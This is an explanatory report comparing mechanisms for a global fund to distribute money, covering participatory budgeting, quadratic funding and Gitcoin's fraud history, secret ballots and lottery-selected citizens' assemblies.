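Organised groups can win easily when turnout is low. In Portugal's 2018 vote, two of the most popular projects concerned bullfighting, one promoting it and one opposing it. Goulart and Falanga (2022), in *Co-production and Voice in Policymaking*, point out that bullfighting was not a priority for most Portuguese. But most people belong to no association, so existing groups could outvote everyone else.

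Projects in the 2017 vote received about 130 votes on average, so a club with 500 members might have won a project worth up to €300,000. Under equal shares, the club could still have organised, but its members would have controlled only about €19,000 between them, assuming one vote per person.

Officials have power before anyone votes because they screen the public's proposals. South Korean ministries accepted 12.5% of the public's ideas in 2021 and 4% in 2023, and of the 83 ideas they accepted in 2024, only 13 received money. Some screening is necessary, since people propose things that are illegal, impossible or already under way. But a ministry can also reject ideas because they would embarrass it, and outsiders cannot easily tell why an idea was rejected unless the ministry publishes its reasons.

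A government can also put its own plans on the ballot. Paris says residents now decide a quarter of the city's investment, up from the 5%, or €100 million a year, described in *Participatory budgeting in Paris* (Véron, 2019). But the Council of Europe notes that some of the projects are ones the city regularly pays for anyway, such as renovating schools and libraries. Several of the 2025 winners are school renovations. Although voters can choose which school comes first, the 25% figure overstates how much new power they have.

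Researchers have tested capture by local elites most directly in aid projects, where an outside donor pays and villagers choose, which is also the closest setting to a global fund. Beath, Christia and Enikolopov (2017), in *Direct Democracy and Resource Allocation*, randomly assigned 250 Afghan villages to choose projects either by secret ballot or in a customary meeting. Village elites swayed the meetings but not the ballots, and villagers were more satisfied after a ballot. Olken (2010), in *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods*, ran a similar experiment in 49 Indonesian villages. Villagers chose broadly similar projects by either method, but were again much happier with the ballot.

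Elite capture may also do less harm than people fear. In *Does Elite Capture Matter?*, Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) found that Indonesian village leaders and their relatives were more likely to receive some welfare benefits. Ending this would have raised the programmes' total benefit by less than 1%, because the leaders were few and only slightly richer than their neighbours. But these were modest benefits in small villages, and larger sums would attract people with much more power than a village head.

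### The Paris assembly and the ballot

Paris has tried giving people chosen by lottery some control of the agenda. In 2021 the city council created a permanent citizens' assembly of 100 residents. Since its second term, 80 members have come from the electoral roll, 15 have been residents from outside the European Union and five have been aged 16 or 17, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Paris*. One of the assembly's designers wrote in *Paris's standing Citizens Assembly has real teeth, shaping policy and laws* that the members would choose the theme of the following year's participatory budget, worth €100 million.

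It is less clear how much the assembly has used this power. Mehr Demokratie's account of its first three terms, written partly with AI, covers its proposals on homelessness, energy-saving renovation and the street code but does not mention a budget theme. In 2025, the assembly did persuade the council to adopt 20 measures that give residents more say in city decisions.

Letting people chosen by lottery set the theme seems useful for a global fund, even if Paris has done little with the idea. Officials and lobbies would find it harder to influence the choice. A similar group could also take over the screening that Korean ministries do now, though that would depend on how well a few hundred strangers can judge technical proposals.

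### What would break across borders

The same building costs far more in a rich country than in a poor one. At Paris's turnout, about 640 million people would vote worldwide, roughly as many as voted in India's 2024 general election, the largest ever held. If they shared $100 billion equally, each would have about $156. A classroom that costs $16,000 in Malawi would need about 100 supporters, while one that costs $310,000 in Norway would need about 2,000. Equal shares probably help the fund, because they steer money to places where a dollar buys more. Funding the projects with the most votes would ignore cost until the money ran out, so it would favour expensive projects with many supporters. Norwegians might ask for larger shares to match their prices, but a fund that gave more dollars to Norwegians than to Malawians would be hard to defend.

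The International Telecommunication Union estimated in 2025 that about 2.2 billion people were offline, most of them in poorer countries. An online vote would therefore shift money towards people who are already better off. Portugal accepted votes by free text message, and Paris put out 505 ballot boxes. A global fund would need similar options in places without electricity or reliable roads. Each option would also need protection against fake voters.

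A world ballot could list too many projects for anyone to read. Portugal's 2018 ballot had 691 projects for about 10 million people. With the same number of projects per person, a world ballot would have more than 550,000, and a voter who spent a minute on each would need more than a year of nonstop reading. Paris keeps its lists short by splitting the ballot by district. Of its 261 projects in 2025, 19 were for the whole city and the rest were for particular districts, so a resident had about 30 to read.

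Even a short list of projects is hard to vote on well, because twenty projects can form about a million combinations, too many for anyone to rank. Many cities ask voters only to pick a few favourites (up to two in Wrocław, three in Toulouse and ten in Warsaw). *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) points out that when a voter approves projects that cost more than the whole budget, the ballot shows little about which ones the voter would give up. In "knapsack voting", each voter instead picks a set of projects that fits the budget. This gives better information but takes voters more effort, and it would be difficult by text message.

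Voters usually see only a short description of a project. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, where residents divide $1 million a year, the descriptions contain no detailed plan. *Truth-Revealing Participatory Budgeting* (2026) argues that votes therefore depend partly on guesses about whether a project will work. Cambridge residents can ask around and later see the result for themselves, but someone in Peru cannot easily check on a clinic in Chad.

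Voters are not very good at catching theft either, even on local projects. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) studied road building in 608 Indonesian villages. The share of money that went missing fell by 8 percentage points when villages were told that government auditors would certainly come, while inviting more residents to oversight meetings made little difference on average. A global fund should therefore pay for auditors rather than rely on voters to watch the builders. It could also hire charities or UN agencies where people distrust their government, as the health fund does. But a charity cannot build a school without official permission, and a hostile government could punish people for proposing the wrong project or tell them how to vote.

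**Joint projects.** Equal shares could work well for a project that helps every country. If half of the 640 million voters supported a $10 billion warning system for epidemics, it would cost each supporter about $31. A $240,000 clinic with 2,000 supporters would cost each of them $120, so the warning system would be funded first. But voters would still be tempted to let others pay for the system, as they would be if they received cash, because a voter could leave it off the ballot and keep the full $156 for local projects.

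## Would quadratic funding work between rich and poor countries?

Quadratic funding is meant to remove the temptation to let others pay for joint projects, such as an epidemic warning system. A global fund could sponsor it by topping up people's gifts from a matching pool.

### The formula and why it should work

Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, proposed that each project should receive

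(√gift 1 + √gift 2 + √gift 3 + …)²

Quadratic funding sets a project's total funding by adding the square roots of all the gifts to it and squaring the sum. The gifts cover part of this total and the matching pool covers the rest.

Ordinary charity raises too little for such projects. If 100 people would each gain five cents from every dollar spent, a $1 gift would do $5 of good, but the giver would get back only five cents, so a selfish person wouldn't give.

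Under the formula, a gift also brings in matching money. If all 100 people have given $1 each, one more cent from any of them raises the project's total by about a dollar. Each giver therefore keeps adding money until another dollar for the project is worth one cent to them. The last dollar is then worth one cent to each of 100 people, or $1 in all, which is what it costs. This is the best size for the project, because each earlier dollar was worth more than $1 to the group and each further dollar would be worth less.

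The same reasoning works when gifts differ. Each giver stops when the personal benefit from one more dollar equals

√(own gift) ÷ (sum of the square roots of all gifts)

These fractions always add up to 1, so the last dollar brings the givers $1 of benefit in total, without any official having to find out what anyone wants.

The proof assumes that people care only about their own benefit, act alone and cannot pose as several people. It also assumes that each extra dollar helps a little less than the one before, and that givers ignore the cost of the match, which is more realistic when an outside sponsor pays for it than when their taxes do. For a global fund, the most important assumption is that everyone starts with a fair share of basic resources, for example the same amount each.

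### When the matching pool is too small

The match grows with the square of the number of givers. A thousand people giving $1 each would get a project $1 million, and a million people would get it $1 trillion. In theory, people would respond by giving less. If 100 million people wanted a $10 billion warning system, each would need to give only a ten-thousandth of a cent. Nobody can send a payment that small, and a gift of that size would effectively be a vote.

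In practice the sponsor sets a budget and scales every match down by the same factor:

payment = gifts + (pool ÷ all matches due) × match due

Pasquini (2020), in *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements*, studied two rounds at Gitcoin, the platform that has used the method longest. The formula called for matches worth roughly 10 to 20 times the pool. In the main categories, the matches due exceeded the pool in less than four days, and in a few cases by the second day. After that, a gift to one project reduced the matching money for the others.

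Scaling down the matches leaves good projects too small. If the pool covers only a tenth of the matches due, people stop giving when another dollar would still bring roughly $10 of benefit. Scaled matches also do not divide the limited money perfectly between projects. Pasquini (2022), in *Optimal Allocation of Limited Funds in Quadratic Funding*, showed that a sponsor could fix the division by paying out only the pool and keeping the gifts for the next round, provided that people know what everyone else wants. But a gift could then add less to a project than the giver paid. If the pool covered only a two-hundredth of the total set by the formula, 100 people who gave $1 each would get $50 for their project.

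The table compares five sets of gifts. The last column assumes that the pool covers a tenth of the matches due.

| Gifts to one project | Sum given | Total under the formula | Total with a scaled-down match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people give $1 each | $100 | $10,000 | $1,090 |
| One person gives $100 | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| One person splits $100 among 100 false accounts | $100 | $10,000 | $1,090 |
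| Ten people give $1,000 each | $10,000 | $100,000 | $19,000 |
| 1,000 people give one cent each | $10 | $10,000 | $1,009 |

A person with 100 false accounts gets as much as 100 real people. If the project is the fraudster's own, they get the $100 back along with the match, so they profit by $990 even in the scaled-down version. A Sybil attack therefore does more damage here than in ordinary charity, where splitting a gift gains nothing. Buterin and colleagues wrote that without reasonable control of such fraud, quadratic funding "simply cannot get off the ground". They recommended identity checks, audits of small groups that receive large matches, and fines much larger than the sums stolen.

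### Rich givers and poor givers

Even without fraud, ten people who give $1,000 each get ten times as much for their project as 1,000 people who give a cent each. Taking the square root of each gift reduces the advantage of wealth but doesn't remove it, because a gift 100,000 times as large still counts 316 times as much.

If everyone in Norway and Malawi gave 0.1% of their country's GDP per person, each Norwegian would give about $90 and each Malawian about 70 cents. Under quadratic funding, one Norwegian would then count as much as 11 Malawians. If each country's people backed one national project, Norway's project would get about eight times as much money as Malawi's, although Norway has a quarter as many people.

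This follows from the goal that Buterin and colleagues set, which is to create the most value in dollars. How much people will pay depends on how much they have. A mother in Malawi who badly needs a clinic and can spare 10 cents counts a tenth as much as a Norwegian who would quite like a new park and gives $10. Among people with similar incomes this may not matter much. But a global fund would exist largely because the world's resources are not shared fairly, so the proof fails in the conditions the fund is meant to address. A dividend of $120 a year would hardly change that.

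### Equal credits instead of money

The obvious way to remove the influence of wealth is to give everyone the same number of credits, which they can spend only on the ballot. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (Georgescu, Fox and colleagues, 2024) develops rules for a close relative of quadratic funding, in which the credits a person spends on a project equal the square of the votes they cast for it. With 100 credits, a person could cast ten votes for one project, or five votes for each of four projects.

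Credits also let voters support joint projects while giving up little support for local ones. A voter who spends one credit on the epidemic warning system and 99 on a local clinic casts one vote for the system and 9.95 for the clinic, only a twentieth of a vote less than if all 100 credits had gone to the clinic. Under equal shares, supporting the system could use up a fifth of a voter's money.

But credits are a weaker measure of how much people care than the money in the original formula. Someone who gives $50 gives up $50 of other things, which is decent evidence that the project matters to them. Credits can't be used for anything else, so people will spend them all even if they care little about anything on the ballot.

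The fund would also have to decide whether to square the votes when it divides the money. Suppose Ethiopians and Gambians each put all their credits into a single project for their own country, and the two countries share $100 billion.

| How the money follows the votes | Ethiopia, per person | The Gambia, per person |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the square of each project's votes | $740 | $15 |
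| In proportion to each project's votes | $726 | $726 |

Squaring makes sense for a project that any number of people can use at once, such as a vaccine formula, because each new user adds benefit at no extra cost. The same reasoning fails for clinics, because 48 times as many people need about 48 times as many clinics. A fund that paid for both would have to use proportional payments at least for national projects such as clinics.

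Optimism, a blockchain network that rewards useful software after people have built it, tried giving equal credits to voters it had selected. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2024) found in *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* that two voters with different favourites both gain if each gives half of their credits to the other's project. A voter with 100 credits can cast ten votes for one project, but two voters who trade this way get about 14 votes for each project. By the same arithmetic, if 100 voters with different favourites each spread their credits evenly over all 100 projects, each project would get 100 votes instead of ten. Optimism used quadratic voting only in its first round and then moved to averages and medians.

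Free credits would also make false accounts more attractive, because fraudsters would no longer have to contribute any money. The scheme would depend even more on an identity system that covers billions of people.

### What happened at Gitcoin

Gitcoin is an online platform that funds open-source software, which anyone may use and change, along with other projects that mostly serve the Ethereum blockchain network. It began using quadratic funding around 2019. Companies and foundations supply the pool, organisers vet the projects, and people then have a couple of weeks to donate.

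Gitcoin Grants grew quickly. In Round 6, 1,526 people gave about $228,000, and the matching pool added $175,000 (Buterin 2020, *Gitcoin Grants Round 6 Retrospective*). The biggest round raised $6.1 million in December 2021, according to *Gitcoin Grants Rounds*, a history that an AI model wrote from Gitcoin's forum posts and that misdates some early rounds. By June 2022, a round drew almost 45,000 accounts.

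Many of those accounts were false. Gitcoin's *GR14 Governance Brief* reports that the fraud team flagged 16,073 of the 44,886 contributors in June 2022 and stopped their gifts from drawing any match. The same analysis estimated from human reviews that only about 9,900 accounts, or 22%, were false, though people often repeat the flagged total as the number of fakes. The team had therefore flagged at least 6,000 accounts that reviewers would probably have passed. It blamed this partly on a cut in human checks, from 12,000 in the previous round to 3,000, which saved about $14,000.

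| Round | Estimated share of false accounts | Share of accounts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 11 (late 2021) | 6% | 5% |
| 12 (December 2021) | 16% | 28% |
| 13 (March 2022) | 14% | 12% |
| 14 (June 2022) | 22% | 36% |

Gitcoin missed some fake contributors in two of these rounds and excluded many real people in the other two. In the next round, it flagged 9,176 of 39,758 contributors (23%), according to its *GR15 Fraud Report*.

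Gitcoin also described the June 2022 result as $879,000 of fraud prevented. That sum appears to be what the flagged accounts gave, about a quarter of all gifts, not what they would have taken from the matching pool. Many of their owners donated in the hope that projects would later give free cryptocurrency to every account that had donated, not to get money from the pool. But their gifts would still have changed how the matching money was divided.

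To prevent fraud, Gitcoin also let donors raise the weight of their gifts from 50% to as much as 150% by linking accounts at Google, the code-sharing site GitHub and similar services. A gift from someone with enough linked accounts could count three times as much as the same gift from someone with none. In a global scheme, that bonus would favour people in rich countries, who already have more influence because they can give more.

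### Popular projects

Honest donors also sent much of the money to a few projects. In its sixth round, Gitcoin set aside matching money for Black communities, and more than 80% of it went to one recipient, Black Girls CODE. Buterin guessed that donors knew the group from earlier rounds while the other projects were new, and that people who work in software understand coding lessons better than bail funds. Donors in rich countries would have the same difficulty judging projects in countries they know little about.

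In late 2021 one project captured about 65% of a category's funding, according to *Gitcoin Grants Rounds*, and Gitcoin responded by capping any project's match at 2.5% of the pool. A cap stops one project from taking everything, but it applies no matter how much a project needs. With a pool of $210 billion, a 2.5% cap would limit the match for a $10 billion epidemic warning system to about half its cost, however many people supported it.

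For *Fair Decisions through Plurality*, Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025) interviewed eight volunteers who had managed Gitcoin rounds. Six complained that quadratic funding rewarded the most popular projects too much, and several called it a "popularity contest". Donors had little time to read descriptions, so they picked names they remembered. One manager thought this corrected itself, because a heavily promoted project that delivered nothing lost support after a round or two. Support would shift more slowly across borders, where donors rarely see the results.

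### Rewarding agreement between different groups

Miller and colleagues trace part of the problem to the assumption that people are selfish. They proved that if even one giver cares about another person's benefit, quadratic funding spends too much and no longer reaches the best result. This happens because the formula counts that benefit once as the recipient's gain and again as the giver's sympathy. A large group of friends can therefore pull money away from a smaller group that would benefit more.

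That theorem, like the original proof, measures benefit in dollars. If Norwegians gave to a Malawian clinic out of concern for its patients, much of the resulting match would count as waste under the theorem, because the patients themselves could pay so little. People running a fund to help the poor would not count it as waste. Altruism from rich givers may be one of the few things that would move matching money towards poor countries.

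Connection-oriented quadratic funding, the replacement that Miller and colleagues designed, raises a project's match only when people from different groups support it. It works in four steps:

1. Sort the givers into groups. A person may belong to several, with weights that add up to 1.
2. For each pair of groups, add up the project's gifts from people in the one group but not the other, and do the same the other way round.
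3. Multiply the two sums and take the square root.
4. Add the results for all the pairs to get the match, and then scale it to fit the pool.

Suppose again that 100 people give $1 each, and that nobody belongs to more than one group. Before scaling, the match depends on how varied they are:

| The 100 givers | Match |
|---|---|
| All in one group | $0 |
| Two groups of 50 | $100 |
| Ten groups of ten | $900 |
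| 100 groups of one (ordinary quadratic funding) | $9,900 |

False accounts gain little if they are all in the same group, so the choice of groups matters. Gitcoin lacked good data on which groups its donors belonged to, so it treated everyone who gave to a project as a group. One manager objected that this penalises people who independently judge the same projects to be good. An earlier way of grouping donors failed because colluding donors could appear unconnected by each adding a few small gifts to different projects.

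The researchers tested the method in a simulation with 25 people in five groups. It came closer to the best possible result than ordinary quadratic funding or plain donations at every level of altruism they tried. It still performed well when group membership was a poor guide to who cared about whom. But the simulation had a single project and unlimited matching money, so it did not test competition for a fixed pool, which was the main problem at Gitcoin.

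Since late 2023, organisers have used the new method, alone or blended with the old one, in 32 of 38 rounds, which paid out about $4 million. All eight managers thought the new method divided money better, though half worried that smaller matches for popular projects would discourage people from taking part. Eight volunteers from one community are a small sample, and Gitcoin employed one of the three researchers part-time during some of this work.

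A global fund could use countries as the groups. A project would then draw a match only if people in several countries backed it, which would suit an epidemic warning system but not a village clinic. Fraud would require fake accounts in many countries. But richer countries would still have more influence. If Americans gave $1 billion to a project and Ethiopians gave $1 million, the American gifts would count about 32 times as much, so this version would need equal credits too.

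### Bribes and secret gifts

Matching makes it cheap to buy support. With the 100 people who gave $1 each and a match scaled down to a tenth, one more $1 gift would bring the project about $21. Its owner could pay someone $15 to make that gift and still gain about $6. In rural Kenya, $15 is nearly two weeks' income for a person at the extreme poverty line.

Buterin and colleagues expected large conspiracies to collapse because each member would gain by cheating. In their example, 100 people each give $1,000 to a sham project, which receives $1 million and pays each of them $10,000. A member who secretly gives nothing still gets $9,801 and keeps the $1,000, ending up $801 better off than if they had contributed.

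Pasquini showed that projects can keep up an exchange of gifts when funding rounds repeat with no fixed end, since anyone who cheats loses the favour next time. In two rounds in 2020, at least 20% of the gifts from one project's team to another project came with a gift in return. Some of these teams may have given because they admired each other's work, and it is hard to tell those gifts from a deal using the records.

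Secret giving is one defence against bribery. MACI (Minimal Anti-Collusion Infrastructure) uses cryptography so that givers cannot prove how they gave, while everyone can still check the total. A briber therefore cannot be sure that the bribe worked. *Analyzing MACI in Zuzalu’s Second Set of QF Rounds* compares public and secret rounds in Zuzalu, a community with close ties to Ethereum. If secrecy had reduced bribery, gifts should have become more varied. Their daily variety rose in the technology round, though the increase was not statistically significant, and fell in the rounds for events. Donors to some events looked more alike than before.

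These results are weak evidence either way, because the two sets of rounds differed in which projects took part and how many. The secret rounds drew far fewer accusations of kickbacks, which may reflect clearer rules as well as secrecy. But MACI cannot stop friends from helping each other, and a briber could still pay people to film themselves giving just before the deadline. The analysts suggested combining secret gifts with the connection-oriented method, a combination they believed nobody had yet tried.

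Secrecy might matter more for a global fund than for Gitcoin, because it would also make it harder for a government to punish people for supporting a project it opposes. Secrecy would not help much where the government can watch people use their phones.

### From one method to several

By 2025 Gitcoin no longer relied on quadratic funding alone. The round it opened in October 2025 had more than $1.8 million for six areas of work, and the organisers in each area chose their own method for distributing the money. Gitcoin lists six methods, including quadratic funding, private voting and payment for results.

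One of these rounds, described in the *GG24 Public Goods Tooling Development Round* (2026) retrospective, replaced quadratic funding with "conviction voting", in which support counts for more the longer a voter keeps it on a project. The round paid out $83,800 in advance, most of it controlled by a council of nine specialists. Three judges then awarded another $40,000 according to what the projects had achieved. Running the round cost $20,000. The project the judges rated highest had received nothing in advance, while one that had received $10,000 finished near the bottom. Even a well-informed council picked some wrong projects, so it seems sensible to hold back part of the money until the results are in, although poor communities often cannot start work without money up front.

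Gitcoin has also shrunk. It closed its grants software unit in mid-2025, and by the end of that year its foundation had a $17 million treasury and two full-time staff. For 2026, it planned a single-topic test round funded mostly by outsiders.

*FDD*, an article about Gitcoin's fraud team, estimates that Gitcoin distributed almost $60 million in its first 13 rounds. In a comment on the *Gitcoin DAO 2026 Budget Request*, a former leader credits quadratic funding with $70 million in "outcomes". Both figures seem high for rounds that started at a few thousand dollars and peaked at $6.1 million, so they may include other programmes.

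Even if the $70 million figure for Gitcoin's total is right, a $7 trillion global fund could pay out $210 billion each year, about 3,000 times that total and 34,000 times Gitcoin's largest round.

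## Can a lottery choose people to represent the world?

Project votes and matched gifts give the most influence to people who take part, and people without a phone, spare time or spare money usually don't. With sortition, organisers invite people by lot instead. They could use it to fill a citizens' assembly, a board of trustees or a jury that judges grant applications.

### From invitations to a panel

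Most people invited to join a panel refuse, and those who accept are not typical of the population, so organisers choose members in two stages instead of simply drawing names from a population register. They first invite thousands of people at random and form a pool from those who accept. A computer then draws the panel from this pool under quotas, which set a minimum and maximum number of members for each sex, age group, level of education and so on.

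Quotas conflict with another attraction of lotteries, that everyone has the same chance. An Austrian council that gave away €25 million of an heiress's money had 50 seats and 1,422 volunteers. *Participation in the Good Council* (Haselmayer, 2025) reports that 502 of the volunteers had university degrees, but the quotas gave graduates only eight seats, an average chance of 1.6%. The 126 volunteers with only compulsory schooling competed for 12 seats, an average chance of 9.5%.

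Using several quotas at once can shut some volunteers out entirely. Suppose 100 people volunteer for ten seats, and the panel must have five women, five men, five graduates and five non-graduates. The pool contains 45 women with degrees, five women without, five men with degrees and 45 men without. Five women with degrees and five men without would meet every quota. If the computer always picked a panel like that, the women without degrees and the men with degrees would never serve. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) similarly warns that having the right numbers of women and of young people does not guarantee the right number of young women.

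Older software for selecting citizens' assemblies added members one at a time and tried to avoid breaking a quota later, but it did not control each volunteer's chance of selection. In *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies*, Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021) tested one widely used program on data from ten real panels and found that some volunteers had almost no chance in nine of them. One panel had 1,727 volunteers for 110 seats, so the average chance was 6.4%, but the unluckiest volunteer's chance was at most 0.03%.

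Flanigan and colleagues wrote a replacement called LEXIMIN, which many organisers now use. It works in four steps:

1. Build a list of panels that meet every quota, and keep adding panels as long as they help with the next step.
2. Give each panel on the list a probability, so that the volunteer with the lowest chance of serving has the highest chance possible.
3. Raise the second-lowest chance as far as possible without reducing the lowest, then the third-lowest, and so on.
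4. Draw one panel at random, using those probabilities.

In the ten-seat example, LEXIMIN could choose a panel with one woman without a degree and one man with a degree half the time, and a panel with no one from either group the other half. Every volunteer would then have exactly a 10% chance. In the real panel with 110 seats, the lowest chance any volunteer had rose to 2.6%. Across all ten panels, the lowest chance was between 26% and 65% of what a lottery without quotas would have given.

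LEXIMIN's weaknesses would matter more if the seats controlled a lot of money. De Azevedo and Gölz (2026), in *Maximally Random Sortition*, point out that it draws from a short list of panels, so some volunteers may almost always serve together or never do. Their method gives every valid panel the same chance, as if someone kept drawing random panels until one met the quotas. It tends to produce a better mix of overlapping groups, but volunteers' chances are less equal than under LEXIMIN.

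Volunteers can also lie about themselves. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) explains that LEXIMIN raises the lowest chances without limiting the highest, so someone who falsely claims a rare combination of traits could gain a very high chance of a seat. Limiting the highest chances often leaves many people with no chance. National organisers can check some claims against official records, but where a village has no records, nobody could easily check when a farmer there left school.

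### How the global assemblies found their members

The world has no population register, so the two global assemblies held so far drew places by lottery, then drew people from those places. A network of civil society groups ran the first assembly, on climate change, in 2021 with 100 members. The second, on food and climate, had 105 members and met online from January to March 2026.

For the 2021 assembly, a computer placed 100 points on the world map, using NASA data on population density so that crowded areas were more likely to get one. The organisers then looked for a local group near each point, such as a library, sports club or religious group, to be its "community host". Global Assembly's *The Core Assembly* says that the organisers asked each host to find four to six people, mostly by knocking on doors and talking to people in the street. A second lottery picked one person for each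 point from a pool of 675, under quotas for sex, age, education and opinion on climate change.

The members closely matched the world's population. Half were women, and 32% did not think climate change was a global crisis, compared with 33% of people worldwide. UNA-UK, a British charity that supports the United Nations, reported that 70% earned $10 a day or less.

The local stage was often not random, though. For *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis* (2023), Curato, Chalaye and colleagues interviewed members who knew their hosts from language courses or charity work, or called them friends, although the rules required at least two degrees of separation. Lockdowns made door-knocking impossible in many places, and a host in a Latin American city said it was too dangerous to approach strangers. Hosts in authoritarian countries found it hard to invite strangers to a political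 event. A global fund would have a bigger problem, because a place on a host's shortlist of six for a powerful seat would be a valuable favour.

The 2026 assembly kept the same basic design but asked each host for five to ten candidates. *The Civic Assembly*, from the Global Citizens' Assembly, also describes limits on the number of members from any country or region, and a preference for including at least 60 countries. The countries most vulnerable to climate change, most of them in the Global South, got slightly more than their share. The 2021 draw missed Haiti and all the Pacific islands.

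Extra weight for vulnerable countries makes sense in an assembly on climate, and an assembly for a global fund could do the same for poor countries. But its members might have to decide how much more the poor should get, and extra seats for poor countries would settle part of that question in advance. The public might still accept those seats. Loughborough University's *People are more likely to trust climate assemblies when those most affected* reports a 2026 study in which people considered climate assemblies more legitimate if half the seats were reserved for those most affected than if all the members were chosen at random.

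### A hundred seats or a thousand

In an assembly of 100 people, each seat represents about 83 million people, and fewer than 20 countries have that many. In 2021, 49 countries had a seat and 144 members of the United Nations had none. Singapore, with 0.07% of the world's people, had a seat, while Japan and Mexico, with about 1.6% each, did not.

That was ordinary bad luck. If a group makes up a share *p* of humanity, the chance that it has nobody among *n* random members is

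(1 − *p*)ⁿ

For a group that makes up 1% of humanity, this is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or 37%. Random draws also blur opinions. If the world is split evenly on a question, the typical error in the assembly's split (its standard error) is

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ *n*)

or five percentage points with 100 members.

| | 100 seats | 1,000 seats |
|---|---|---|
| People per seat | 83 million | 8.3 million |
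| Chance that a group of 83 million has no member | 37% | 0.004% |
| Chance that Malawi (22 million people) has no member | 77% | 7% |
| Standard error if the world is evenly split | 5 points | 1.6 points |
| Chance that fewer than half the members back a plan that 55% of the world supports | 13% | Under 0.1% |

These figures assume a simple random draw. Quotas match the population more closely on the traits they cover. For example, reserving half the seats for women ensures they hold exactly half. But organisers can't set a quota for opinions on dividing AI wealth without first surveying people worldwide.

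The organisers of the 2021 assembly hope to hold one with 1,000 members. *Global Citizens' Assemblies* (Bummel, Curato and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that a true sample of humanity would need more than 5,000, and calls that unworkable, partly because of cost. Cost would be a small obstacle for a rich fund. The 2021 assembly cost about $1 million for about 100 members, so an online assembly of 1,000 might cost $10 million, or 0.005% of a yearly payout of $210 billion. Conversation is harder to scale up. Members in 2021 mostly talked in groups of four to six, and a thousand people would need about 200 such groups, most of which would never hear from each other. *Global assemblies*, by the Global Citizens' Assembly, gives this difficulty as the reason for having only about 100 members.

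Replacing the members regularly partly solves this problem. Permanent citizens' assemblies typically do so every six months or every year, according to *Temporal Panel Selection in Ongoing Citizens' Assemblies* (2026). If a global fund drew 100 new people each year, Malawi's chance of never having a member over ten years would fall to 7%, the same as with one body of 1,000. But each year's vote would still have a standard error of five percentage points. A small rotating body would therefore suit routine decisions, while a body of 1,000 would be better for rare and important ones, such as choosing the formula for dividing the money.

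### Who says yes?

A larger panel does not correct for self-selection, the difference between people who agree to take part and those who don't. Typically about 5% of the people invited to a citizens' assembly agree. The Austrian council invited 10,000 people and 14.2% agreed, perhaps because it paid €1,200 a weekend, compared with €100 at the country's official climate assembly. The council also drew a lot of press attention.

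Even then, graduates made up 35% of the Austrian volunteers but about 16% of the population, while people with only compulsory schooling made up 9% of the volunteers and about 24% of the population. Haselmayer found that money mattered most to unemployed volunteers and those less interested in politics, so good pay probably widens the pool. Few volunteers thought wealth in Austria was fairly distributed, and the organisers corrected for this with a quota. Most assemblies could not have done so, as *Citizen-informed scenarios to shape energy demand reduction strategies* (2026) notes that organisers seldom ask about political views when they select members, which has left some assemblies politically lopsided.

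Quotas rest on the assumption that a 60-year-old woman who volunteers thinks much like the women of her age who refused. Bechtold, Gangl and colleagues tested this in Austria in 2023 for their paper *Representative Personalities*. The national statistics office sent 14,999 people one of three invitations to a one-day assembly on the pandemic. The usual letter asked for ideas and solutions, another asked for personal experiences, and the third stressed that every point of view mattered.

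The letter about points of view raised the odds of acceptance by nearly a fifth compared with the usual letter. But it worked on people who had finished high school, and it seems to have discouraged people over 60 who had not. A kinder letter can therefore make the pool larger but less balanced.

The people who came also felt more in control of their lives than the general population, averaging 3.95 on a five-point scale against 3.50 in a separate survey. The letter about points of view lowered its recruits' average by 0.13 to 0.18 points, which closed only part of the gap. Age may explain some of the difference, since the survey only included people up to age 59 and assembly members could be as old as 89. Still, a group that feels in control might underestimate how much help other people need and prefer business grants to a steady income. Quotas could correct for this only if the organisers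 measured it.

### The argument over lotteries

In the book *Lottocracy*, the philosopher Alexander Guerrero argues that lotteries should replace elections altogether. Voters know too little to hold politicians to account, Guerrero says, so rich donors and industries can capture those politicians. In *A Lottocratic Political System Would Empower Ordinary People*, McManus (2025) interviews Guerrero about using lotteries to break the power of economic elites. People picked at random owe nothing to donors and have no campaign to pay for. Guerrero's plan, described in Greene's *Lottocracy* (2026), calls for 20 legislatures, each responsible for one subject. Each would have 450 members, and 3,000 new people would join across all 20 every year, so a term would last about three years.

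Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, focuses more on the quality of decisions. Elections favour confident, educated and well-connected people, who tend to think alike. In Landemore's view, a random group notices more sides of a problem and can reach better answers even if its members are less expert. This argument is strong for a global fund, since few senior officials have lived on $3 a day.

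Opponents reply that nobody has authorised the members to decide for anyone else. *Why Citizens' Assemblies should not have Decision-making Power*, by Cristina Lafont and Nadia Urbinati, rejects binding powers for such bodies. Voters cannot remove a bad member of a lottery-chosen body at the next election, as they can a bad politician. Another contributor to the same GLOBALCIT debate, which is titled *Representing European citizens*, argues that everyone else becomes a bystander, and that members might follow their own odd opinions or do the bare minimum to draw a salary.

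This objection is strongest where a lottery would replace an election that people already have. Nobody elects a world government, so a Malawian farmer would also have no vote over a global fund run by states or a foundation's board. But the objection still matters. Mellier and Wilson, who helped to organise the 2021 assembly, admit in *A Global Citizens' Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis* (2023) that nobody could give it the mandate that a national assembly gets from a government or parliament. States could give a global fund's assembly such a mandate by agreeing a charter that lists exactly what its members may decide.

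Members do not face re-election, so they do not need to please donors, but they also have no reason to fear the public. Requiring them to publish their reasons and letting a court strike down decisions that break the charter would replace some of the pressure that elections create.

The more serious weakness seems to be that amateurs who serve briefly must rely on staff to write their briefings and pick their experts. The philosopher Niko Kolodny, who reviewed Guerrero's book in Boston Review's *Lottocracy*, fears that powerful people would end up in charge. In *A predictable critique of Guerrero’s Lottocracy* (2025), a supporter of lotteries says that Kolodny's arguments are easy to refute but that Guerrero's book doesn't refute them.

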